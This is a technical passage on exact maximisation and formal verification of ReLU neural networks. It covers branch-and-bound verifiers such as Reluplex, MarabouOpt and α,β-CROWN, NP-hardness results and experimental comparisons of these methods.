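The list is now empty, so the maximum is 1.

The search always returns the exact maximum. Splitting a subproblem keeps all its inputs, because the chosen neuron is either active or inactive on each one. When the list is empty, every permitted input therefore lies in some discarded subproblem. The search discards a subproblem only if its upper bound is no higher than the current incumbent, and the incumbent never falls. So no permitted input gives a higher output than the final incumbent, which is itself the network's output on a permitted input.

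The search is also guaranteed to end, because each split fixes one more ReLU. Once all of them are fixed, the network is a single linear function and the relaxation is exact, so step 2 finds an output equal to the upper bound and step 3 discards the subproblem. N unstable ReLUs give at most 2ᴺ of these fully fixed subproblems, but good bounds let the search discard most branches long before every ReLU is fixed.

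If time runs out, the true maximum lies between the incumbent and the highest upper bound among the open subproblems. Stopping the example after its first row would give the interval from 1 to 1.5. More time cannot widen the interval, because each new subproblem has its parent's constraints plus one more.

The same algorithm can answer yes/no questions if the incumbent starts at the threshold, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed. Suppose the property is that f(x) never exceeds 2. The first upper bound is 1.5, so the search proves the property without a split. For a threshold of 1.2, it needs the split, which brings both bounds below 1.2. For a threshold of 0.5, it stops at once because the first input it tests is a counterexample, with an output of 1.

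### Reluplex and Planet

Two early verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, came from research on automated logical reasoning rather than optimisation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps all the equations true, but lets some variables go outside their limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats a neuron's weighted sum a and its output h as separate variables, and also lets them temporarily violate the rule h = max(0, a).

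The paper's worked example is a network with two neurons. The program has to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises one neuron's h to 0.5, but that neuron's a is still 0. It repairs the pair by raising a to 0.5, which requires raising the input to 0.5. This makes the other neuron's a −0.5, while its h correctly stays at 0. Every constraint now holds, so the program has found an answer without splitting any ReLU.

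Repairs can repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing it five times. On the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others. Reluplex also looks for the cause of each contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth alone led to the contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together instead of exploring their alternatives.

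Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. Both split ReLUs, but Planet uses the triangle relaxation, while Reluplex uses a looser one that replaces the triangle's sloping upper edge with the flat limit h ≤ U.

Seeing the two programs as versions of one algorithm made them easier to improve. Planet computes one relaxation for the whole problem and keeps it throughout the search, whereas Bunel and colleagues recomputed L and U for every subproblem. If we split the second ReLU in the running example instead of the first and keep the original L and U, the upper bound stays at 1.5 on both sides, so the split achieves nothing. If we recompute L and U, the bound falls to 1 on both sides. On the active side, x lies between 1 and 3, so the first ReLU is always active. On the inactive side, x lies between −1 and 1, which shrinks the first neuron's interval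 from [−1, 3] to [−1, 1], and the triangle then allows h₁ to reach only 1.

Recomputing the bounds is slow. In an experiment on the collision-avoidance networks, the new program took about 1.7 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet. The new program still did significantly better overall because it had far fewer subproblems to examine. But on a shallower network that predicts vehicle collisions, it was much slower than the other programs.

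### From yes/no answers to a maximum

Bisection is the simplest way to find a maximum with a yes/no verifier, and it works with any complete verifier, unmodified. In the running example, we know from gradient search and interval arithmetic that the maximum lies between 0 and 3. We first check whether any output exceeds 1.5. None does, so the maximum is at most 1.5. We then check 0.75, and the verifier finds an input whose output exceeds it, so the maximum lies between 0.75 and 1.5. Each call halves the interval, and after 15 calls it is narrower than 0.0001.

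Strong and colleagues used bisection as their baseline, stopping at a gap of 0.0001. For output maximisation, their program first had to make extra calls to find an upper bound. For minimum perturbation it didn't need these calls, because the answer had to lie between zero and the largest change allowed. It first checked the middle of that range, and if it found a bad input within half the largest change, it never had to search the rest of the region.

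Each bisection call starts a new search that repeats much of the previous one, and the calls tend to get harder. Bunel and colleagues found that properties take much longer to decide when they hold or fail by a small margin. As bisection narrows the interval, its thresholds get closer to the true maximum, so the margins shrink. Any exact optimiser has to rule out outputs slightly above the maximum, but an integrated one can do so in a single search.

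*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of yes/no queries by using local search to improve the incumbent between them. Its program, Sherlock, starts from an arbitrary permitted input, computes the gradient there, works out which linear region the input is in, and solves a linear program to find the best point in that region. It repeats this from each new point until the output stops rising. It then uses a MIP to check whether any input gives an output higher by at least a chosen tolerance δ. If one does, the local search resumes from that input. If not, the maximum is less than δ above the incumbent.

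In the running example, a gradient search that starts at x = −0.5 is stuck at an output of 0. With δ = 0.001, Sherlock would check for an input whose output is at least 0.001 and might find x = 0.5. From there, the local search moves to x = 1, where the output is 1. The next check finds no input with an output of at least 1.001, which proves that the maximum is below 1.001. This takes two MIP queries, while bisection from [0, 3] would need twelve for similar precision.

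Dutta and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, because each successful query raises the incumbent by at least δ. It could take up to (p* − u₀)/δ rounds, or 1,000 here, where p* is the true maximum and u₀ is the first output. In tests on thirteen sets of random networks, with δ = 0.001, the average for each set was only 2 to 24 rounds, though one network took 407. They also used Sherlock to show that a controller with three inputs and 500 ReLUs always outputs commands between −2.69 and 3.01.

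Other verifiers need changes to their code. Some compute the exact set of outputs that a network can produce. ExactReach and NNV, for example, pass the input set through the network layer by layer to produce a collection of flat-sided pieces. Strong and colleagues point out that we can find the maximum by solving one linear program per piece and taking the largest answer. In the running example, the pieces are the single value 0, the interval from 0 to 1 and the interval from −1 to 1, and their maxima are 0, 1 and 1.

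With this kind of verifier, finding the maximum may take less computation than answering a yes/no question. Checking that a piece lies inside an acceptable set requires one linear program for each inequality that defines the set, while finding the maximum over the piece requires only one. But there may be exponentially many pieces, and the verifier has to store which inputs led to each piece if we want to know where the maximum occurs. With that record, it can also solve the minimum-perturbation problem by tracing bad outputs back to the inputs that cause them and finding the nearest such input.

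Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming (MIP) are easier to convert into optimisers. They search for any input that violates the property, so their MIP has constraints but no objective. To maximise the output, we remove the constraint that the output must violate the property and add c·f(x) as the objective.

### How MarabouOpt works

To become an optimiser, a verifier that searches by splitting has to change the test it applies to each subproblem. A yes/no search stops at the first counterexample, but an optimiser has to keep it as the incumbent, the best solution found so far, and continue searching. Strong and colleagues made this change to Marabou, a verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm, and called the result MarabouOpt.

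The simplex method normally finds a solution that satisfies all the constraints and then, in a second phase, improves it until it is optimal. Katz and colleagues left out the second phase because a yes/no question doesn't need it. MarabouOpt gives each subproblem's linear program an objective, so the program's optimal value is an upper bound on the subproblem's maximum. If this bound is below the incumbent, MarabouOpt discards the subproblem. If the solution obeys every ReLU, it is the true optimum for the subproblem and may become the new incumbent. Otherwise MarabouOpt splits a ReLU.

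MarabouOpt keeps Reluplex's looser relaxation, in which an unstable ReLU's output can be anything up to U. In the running example, h₁ can be 3 while x is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, so the first upper bound is 3, twice the triangle's bound and no better than interval arithmetic. Splitting the first ReLU still gives bounds of 1 and 0, so the looser relaxation adds no splits here. In a larger network it usually does, but the flat limit takes the simplex method less computation to handle than a sloping edge. MarabouOpt also partly compensates for the looseness by tightening each neuron's bounds before the search, much as MIPVerify does.

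In Strong and colleagues' pseudocode, the incumbent changes only when a relaxed solution is exact. The general algorithm described above also runs the real network on inexact solutions, which takes very little computation and can provide a good incumbent early. In the example, it finds the value 1 before the first split.

### Bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every subproblem is slow for large networks. Bound propagation avoids this by replacing each unstable ReLU with two straight lines that bound it from above and below. The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle. The lower line is αa, where a is the neuron's weighted sum and α is any number from 0 to 1. For any such α, the line is never above max(0, a).

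To bound the running example's output, h₁ − 2h₂, from above, we need the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, because h₂ has a negative coefficient:

h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and h₂ ≥ α(x − 1), so

f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum is at one end of the interval from −1 to 3. It equals 4α at x = −1 and 3 − 4α at x = 3. The upper bound is the larger of the two:

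| α | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 3 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three bounds are valid, but the best is less than half the worst, and it matches the linear program's bound of 1.5.

In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer we replace the ReLUs with lines and then write the weighted sums in terms of the previous layer's outputs, until we have one linear function of the input. We can maximise this function over a box without a solver by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, note that the whole calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient.

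Working backwards usually gives much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it combines the coefficients before it takes the maximum. For the network that adds x to −x, the coefficients cancel and the bound is exactly 0. To draw the lines, we also need L and U for each neuron, which we can find the same way by treating that neuron as the output.

This method is called CROWN. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient steps to find good values of α. It can stop after a few steps, because any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

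### Adding splits and cuts to bound propagation

Plain CROWN cannot fully account for a split. Suppose a network has inputs x and y, each between −1 and 1, and the search has fixed a neuron with weighted sum x − y as active. Only the half of the input square where x ≥ y remains. A linear program can include this inequality, but CROWN still maximises over the whole square.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with multipliers. To see how, suppose we fix the second ReLU of the running example as active, so that x ≥ 1 and h₂ = x − 1. With only one input we could simply shrink the interval, but that doesn't work in general, so we keep it at [−1, 3]. The upper line for h₁ gives

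f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2(x − 1) = 2.75 − 1.25x.

The maximum over the whole interval is 4, at x = −1, although the split has ruled that input out. β-CROWN adds the term β(x − 1), where the multiplier β can be any non-negative number. For inputs that satisfy x ≥ 1, this term is never negative, so the right-hand side is still an upper bound. For inputs that the split has ruled out, a positive β makes the term negative, which lowers the right-hand side. With β = 1.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 1.5.

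A linear program with the original L and U would also give 1.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when L and U are fixed and α and β have their best values. But β-CROWN can also use the split to improve L and U. Here the condition x ≥ 1 raises the first neuron's L from −1 to 1, so that neuron is always active and h₁ = x. With β = 1, the bound becomes

x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 1) = 1,

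which is the true maximum. The program finds values of α and β by gradient steps, and as with α-CROWN, the bound is valid even if they are not the best ones.

Multipliers also reveal combinations of states that no input can produce. If we fix the first ReLU as inactive and the second as active, x must be both at most 0 and at least 1. The two constraints contribute the terms −β₁x and β₂(x − 1). If both multipliers equal β, these terms add up to −β for every x. Raising β then lowers the upper bound without limit, which proves that the subproblem is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with CROWN alone is therefore not complete and still needs a slow linear-programming solver for these cases.

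Cutting planes, the cuts that tightened the MIP encodings, can help here too. In the running example, h₁ ≤ 1 + h₂ holds for every x, since ReLU(x) is never more than 1 above ReLU(x − 1). The relaxed solution at the start of the search has h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0, which violates it. If we add the inequality, then

h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 1 + h₂ − 2h₂ = 1 − h₂ ≤ 1,

and we have proved the maximum without a single split. This inequality links two neurons, so no relaxation that treats each neuron separately can include it. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions that Li and colleagues list, build cutting planes into bound propagation.

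### Why this suits GPUs

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to run efficiently on them. The subproblems also share the same network weights and differ only in their bounds and multipliers, so a GPU can handle many at once, tens of thousands according to Li and colleagues.

The program can therefore examine many more subproblems in the same time. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older verifier that uses the same splitting rule but solves linear programs. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 subproblems per property on average, while the older verifier examined about 1,000. β-CROWN still took a tenth of the time.

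The α,β-CROWN verifier now includes these methods and has a built-in optimisation mode. To minimise a function, it proves a lower bound for each subproblem and uses projected gradient descent to search for inputs that give low values. It discards any subproblem whose lower bound is above the best value found. (For a maximum, the roles of upper and lower bounds are reversed.) The mode also handles functions that are not piecewise linear, such as sines and products. The search stops when it reaches its time or computing limit, so users should check the remaining gap between the best value found and the proved bound before they treat the answer as a proved optimum.

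### Splitting ReLUs or splitting the input box

A program can cut the input box in two instead of fixing a ReLU. Halving the interval [−1, 3] in the running example gives [−1, 1] and [1, 3], and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 on each half. One split is enough here partly because the midpoint happens to be where the second ReLU switches. In general, a smaller box makes more ReLUs stable and narrows the triangles of the others.

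Splitting ReLUs finishes after a finite number of steps, but splitting boxes is not guaranteed to, because even a tiny box can contain a point where some ReLU switches. The relaxation's error still shrinks with the box, so the search can reach any gap above zero.

The better choice depends mainly on the number of inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, while a digit classifier has 784, one per pixel. Halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, but the classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in seconds had only 121 unstable ReLUs on average. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits for this reason. Bunel, Lu and colleagues report in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) that their rule for splitting ReLUs handles image networks with many inputs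 on which earlier methods often fail.

On the collision-avoidance networks, the 2017 study found little difference between splitting ReLUs and halving the longest side of the box. The number of subproblems fell about tenfold when the program instead computed quick, rough bounds for halving each side and chose the most promising. This version settled 98% of the 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79% in two hours.

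α,β-CROWN has a cheaper rule. Bound propagation has already produced a linear function of the inputs, so the program multiplies each input's coefficient (ignoring its sign) by the width of its range, and splits the input with the largest product. An input with a range of 10 and a coefficient of 0.1 scores 1, while an input with a range of 1 and a coefficient of 3 scores 3. The program would split the second of these, although its range is much narrower.

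### Choosing which ReLU to split

Splitting a poorly chosen ReLU can double the work without improving the bound. In the running example, splitting the second ReLU leaves the bound at 1.5 on both sides unless the program also recomputes L and U. Splitting the first ReLU solves the problem with or without recomputing them. One rule that Strong and colleagues mention is to split the ReLU that the relaxed solution violates most. At x = 1, the triangle relaxation has h₁ = 1.5, when the true value is 1, and h₂ = 0, which is correct, so the rule picks the first ReLU.

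A ReLU with a large violation may still have little effect on the output. A widely used rule called BaBSR directly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that the bound on the output can be written as a sum of terms from individual neurons. The constant 0.75 in the first ReLU's upper line is one such term. It appears only because the ReLU is unstable, so fixing the ReLU removes it. BaBSR bases its estimates on these terms. Computing the bound already produces them, so the estimates take almost no extra computation.

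Filtered Smart Branching uses BaBSR to shortlist ReLUs, computes the actual bounds that would result from splitting each one, and picks the best. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 on one image classifier and from 205 to 41 on a deeper one.

### Which subproblem to examine next

It makes sense for an optimiser to start with the subproblem that has the highest upper bound. If that bound is above the true maximum, no incumbent can be high enough to discard the subproblem, so the program must eventually split it, and the overall upper bound cannot fall until it does.

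Verifiers have often taken subproblems in the order in which they created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample, judged by how many ReLUs the search has already fixed and how badly the relaxation violates the property. A second version makes some random choices early on, in case these signs are misleading. On image classifiers, the method was up to 80 times faster than existing ones, with the largest gains on properties that turned out to be false. An optimiser probably has less to gain from a better order, because it has to deal with every open subproblem, whereas a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

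### Comparing two runs of a network

Some safety questions concern two inputs at once. For example, engineers may want to know how much a cruise controller's command can change when its sensor readings change slightly, wherever the car starts from. To find out, the program makes two copies of the network, requires their inputs to be close together, and maximises the difference between their outputs.

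Fukuda and colleagues developed a branch-and-bound method for this problem that splits on differences between the copies. It picks a neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's weighted sum is larger in the first copy and one where it is larger in the second. On 817 test problems, this method solved more, and solved them faster, than splitting individual ReLUs. But knowing which copy has the larger sum doesn't fix either ReLU as active or inactive, so the relaxation may never become exact. The upper bounds are valid, but the gap may not close however long the search runs.

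## What has been proved about how hard the problem is

Branch and bound may have to examine 2ᴺ fully fixed subproblems for a network with N unstable ReLUs. A better algorithm might avoid this, so theorists have asked how fast any algorithm could be. They usually study the yes/no question of whether any permitted input gives an output above a threshold τ. Finding the maximum is at least as hard, since it answers this question for every τ.

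Katz and colleagues argued in the 2017 Reluplex paper that questions of this kind are NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

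### Turning a logic problem into a network

The standard proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A small example is

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, show how to write any such formula as a network with one hidden layer. The inputs p, q and r lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − p stands for "not p". One part of the network subtracts a penalty for each broken clause:

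C = −ReLU(1 − p − q − r) − ReLU(p + q − r − 1).

The other part, B, favours inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. For each variable v it adds

ReLU(v − ½) + ReLU(½ − v),

which is the distance from v to ½. This is largest, at ½, when v is 0 or 1. We maximise B + C:

| p, q, r | B | C | B + C | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Satisfies both clauses |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Breaks the clause p or q or r |
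| 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Breaks the clause not p or not q or r |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not a choice of true and false |

With n variables, the maximum is n/2 if the formula has a solution and at most n/2 − 1 if it has none. To prove the second bound, suppose the formula has no solution, and let s be the total amount by which an input's values change when each is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then B = n/2 − s. The rounded input must break some clause. That clause's three terms are all 0 after rounding, so they add up to at most s before it. The penalty for this clause is therefore at least 1 − s, and B + C is at most n/2 − s − (1 − s) = n/2 − 1.

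A program that can tell whether the network's output ever exceeds n/2 − ½ can solve 3-SAT. The network needs only two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so a formula can be translated into a network quickly.

To complete the proof, we need evidence that lets a computer check a "yes" answer quickly. An activation pattern works, because once we fix the pattern, a single linear program finds the highest output. Katz and colleagues had proposed the input itself as evidence, but they didn't explain why such an input could be written down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange point out this gap and supply the missing argument.

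Sälzer and Lange also found a mistake in the original translation from 3-SAT. It used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small number, to test whether an input was near 0 or 1, but this test accepted every input between 0 and 1. A later version of the Reluplex paper fixed this too, and the theorem was correct despite the mistake.

If the answer is "yes", meaning the network can exceed its limit, a short piece of evidence proves it. If the answer is "no", there may be no short proof, and most researchers believe that for some networks there is none. The list of subproblems that a branch-and-bound search discards proves that the network stays within its limit, but that list can be exponentially long.

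### Simple networks can be hard too

The 3-SAT network has one hidden layer, and we can add its two parts into one output, so the problem is hard even without multiple hidden layers or a complicated output condition. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when all weights and biases are limited to zero, any one positive number and any one negative number, though that construction uses more layers.

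Shrinking the set of permitted inputs doesn't remove the difficulty either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that the threshold question is NP-hard for any input set that contains a small ball, however small, and for any threshold. They start from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights, and ask whether we can divide its nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Their network has one input per node and computes

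f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the edges and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. If we set the inputs to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, each edge between the groups contributes its weight and every other edge contributes nothing. The network has no biases, so halving every input halves the output. If it has a positive output anywhere, it therefore has one arbitrarily close to zero, and adding biases moves this point to wherever the permitted inputs lie.

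Smaller input sets usually make more ReLUs stable. But in the network above, none becomes stable as the ball shrinks, because all of them are designed to switch at the ball's centre.

### Unstable ReLUs, inputs and layers

If the number of unstable ReLUs stays below a fixed limit as networks grow, the number of activation patterns does too, so solving one linear program per pattern takes polynomial time. If every ReLU is stable, a single linear program is enough.

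Having few inputs also limits the number of patterns. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. With five inputs, 100 neurons create at most about 79 million regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable patterns. In general, n neurons and d inputs give at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n neurons. For fixed d, this grows roughly as nᵈ.

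Each further layer can divide every existing region again, so k hidden layers of n neurons give up to roughly nᵏᵈ regions. Even with a single input, depth can have a dramatic effect. Consider

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we feed the result into a second copy of t, the output rises and falls twice, which makes four linear pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs can produce only 21. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that k hidden layers of w neurons each can produce wᵏ pieces.

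*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm based on the region count. It lists the regions created by the first layer, divides each one along the lines or planes where the second layer's neurons switch, and continues to the last layer. It then solves one linear program per region. The running time is nᵏᵈ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is polynomial if the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are both fixed. The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest, because the limit on the number of regions is about 10³⁸ for a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

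Both conditions are necessary unless P = NP. The 3-SAT network has only one hidden layer but needs an input for every variable. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard with a single input if depth is unlimited. Their network encodes many choices in the digits of one number. Its early layers extract the digits, and the remaining layers use them to check a logical formula.

### Why a few inputs can still be hard

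An algorithm soon becomes useless if the exponent of n in its running time grows with the number of inputs, d. A running time like 2ᵈ·n³ would be much better, because for five inputs it is only 32n³. But Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve this, even for one hidden layer, if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This standard assumption, that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, implies that the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to d.

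The proof starts with a graph in which each node has one of k colours. The problem is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input encodes which node we choose. Suppose the two red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, and the two blue nodes 4 and 8. The four possible sums, 5, 9, 6 and 10, are all different, so the sum of the two inputs identifies the pair.

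Three ReLUs can make a narrow spike that reaches 1 at one chosen value and is 0 outside a small interval around it. The network has one spike for every node number and one for every sum that corresponds to an edge. If a valid choice exists, one spike per colour and one per pair of colours can all reach 1 at the same input; otherwise, the maximum is at least 1 lower. Five inputs can therefore encode a choice among very many combinations, while the number of neurons grows only with the number of nodes and edges.

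Each hidden neuron in this construction has only a few non-zero weights, and none is huge. Small, sparse weights therefore don't guarantee easy optimisation, although L1 regularisation and pruning made it much faster in the experiments described earlier. Froese and colleagues also rule out a running time whose exponent grows only in proportion to depth plus the number of inputs. They leave open whether a modest improvement such as nᵈᐟ² is possible for one hidden layer.

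### Approximate answers

Estimating the maximum to within a guaranteed factor is also NP-hard. If we subtract n/2 − 1 from the output of the 3-SAT network, its maximum becomes 1 when the formula has a solution and at most 0 when it has none. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a million of the true maximum would be enough to tell these cases apart. Froese and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any multiplicative factor unless P = NP, and extend the result to networks with few inputs.

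A multiplicative guarantee is awkward because adding a constant to the output changes what it means. Engineers more often want a limit on absolute error, such as half a degree of steering, but the 3-SAT network rules out this guarantee too. Its maximum differs by at least 1 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so a method whose estimates were always within 0.4 of the maximum would solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the difference to at least 1,000, so even estimates within 400 would be enough.

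These results concern guarantees made in advance for every network. A branch-and-bound search that stops early still gives a valid interval, but nobody can promise beforehand that the interval will be narrow.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The 3-SAT network also shows a limit of the triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of n/2 whether or not the formula has a solution. Suppose every input is ½. For each input p, the two ReLUs that measure its distance from ½ both have a weighted sum of 0, and the triangle allows each to output ¼. Together they contribute ½, as they would if p were 0 or 1. The clauses add no penalty, because the three terms in each add up to 1.5.

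L and U are already exact, so tightening them cannot help. Other convex relaxations that treat neurons one at a time cannot help either, because for this network the triangles are already as tight as such a relaxation can be. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. If the formula contains all eight possible clauses on p, q and r, every choice of true and false breaks exactly one clause, and the true maximum is 0.5 but the bound is 1.5. With 100 copies of this formula on separate variables, the true maximum is 50 and the bound is 150.

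A relaxation that constrains several neurons jointly can give a tighter bound than the barrier allows. In the running example, the cut h₁ ≤ 1 + h₂ links two neurons and lowers the bound from 1.5 to the true maximum of 1. The tightest relaxation of a group of neurons is the smallest convex set that contains every combination of values the neurons can take together.

Small groups are not always enough to tighten the bound. Suppose we group the neurons for each clause in the eight-clause network with those for its three variables. The bound stays at 1.5. For each clause, the input (½, ½, ½) is halfway between two opposite true/false assignments that both satisfy it, so the clause's group on its own still allows a full score at that input. The contradiction appears only when we consider the clauses together. Treating all 14 ReLUs as one group does this and gives the true maximum of 0.5.

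The tightest convex relaxation of a whole network has the same maximum as the network. But describing it may take exponentially many inequalities, and a fast method for optimising over it would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Practical verifiers therefore relax small groups of neurons together or add a few selected cuts, and rely on branching to close the remaining gap.

### Input-convex networks

Some networks are easier because of their design. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, except those on any direct connections from the inputs to later layers. The output is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the input, because adding convex functions, multiplying them by positive numbers and applying a ReLU all preserve convexity. The running example isn't input-convex, because it multiplies its second ReLU by −2.

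Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, prove that a single linear program finds the minimum of an input-convex network over a box. The program replaces each ReLU, h = max(0, a), with the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. A solution can make h too large, but later weights are never negative, so this cannot push the output below the network's true value. They also trained an ordinary network and an input-convex one to approximate x², each with two hidden layers of four neurons. The relaxation fell well below the ordinary network's output but matched the input-convex network's output at every input they tried.

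A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. This is because every point in the box is a weighted average of corners, and the function's value at that point is at most the same average of its values at the corners. For a convex network with five inputs, we can find the exact maximum by running the network on all 32 corners, but with 784 inputs there are 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to check.

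Maximisation is still NP-hard when the number of inputs is large. If all the edge weights in the graph network above are positive, the network is input-convex. Its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest total weight of edges that can be cut by dividing the graph's nodes into two groups. Finding that maximum is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

A designer who needs a guaranteed upper limit on a quantity should therefore train an input-convex network on its negative. One linear program then finds the network's minimum, and reversing the sign gives the maximum of the prediction. This works well only if the quantity is roughly concave (dome-shaped). Liu and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the accuracy of three small networks: an ordinary one, an input-convex one trained on the data, and an input-convex one trained on the negated data.

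### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, every exact optimiser will take more than polynomial time on some networks. It doesn't establish whether the networks that engineers train are among them. The 121 unstable ReLUs in Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifier could in principle have 2¹²¹ (about 10³⁶) activation patterns, but the solver finished in seconds because it had to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

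Networks can be hard to verify even when their weights are not exact. The maximum of the 3-SAT network differs by at least 1 between formulas with and without a solution, so it still shows whether a formula has a solution if the errors in the weights are small enough. Soltanalian's 2026 paper finds that random noise in the parameters does not make exact verification easy. Networks of this kind also serve as test problems, as in the sat_relu benchmark of the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

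A theory of easy networks would need to identify a property that trained networks have and that keeps the number of relevant regions small. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which assumptions would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. They suggest training networks to be easy to verify or choosing architectures such as input-convex ones. For an ordinary trained network with many unstable ReLUs, the only way to learn how long a solver will take is to run it.

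## Experiments comparing exact optimisers with each other and with gradient search

In their 2021 paper introducing MarabouOpt, published in *Machine Learning*, Strong and colleagues compared three exact optimisers on 785 problems: MIPVerify, MarabouOpt, and bisection with the unmodified Marabou verifier. Each program had one processor, 8 GB of memory and two hours per problem.

### The 785 problems of 2021

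The problems used three families of networks. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, the TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small image, and the MNIST networks recognise handwritten digits.

There were 425 minimum-perturbation problems. For the digits, the program had to find the smallest change to the pixels, up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that made the network classify the image as a particular wrong digit, or prove that no such change existed. For ACAS Xu, it had to find the smallest change to one input that led to a bad output. The other 360 were output-maximisation problems. For TinyTaxiNet, the program looked for the largest distance from the centre line that the network could output when every pixel might be slightly off. For ACAS Xu, it maximised the difference between two of the network's output scores.

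| Problems | Inputs | ReLUs | Number | MIPVerify | Bisection | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest change | 784 | 100–800 | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu, smallest change | 5 | 300 | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| TinyTaxiNet, largest output | 128 | 32–128 | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 5 | 300 | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Total solved | | | 785 | 469 | 354 | 411 |

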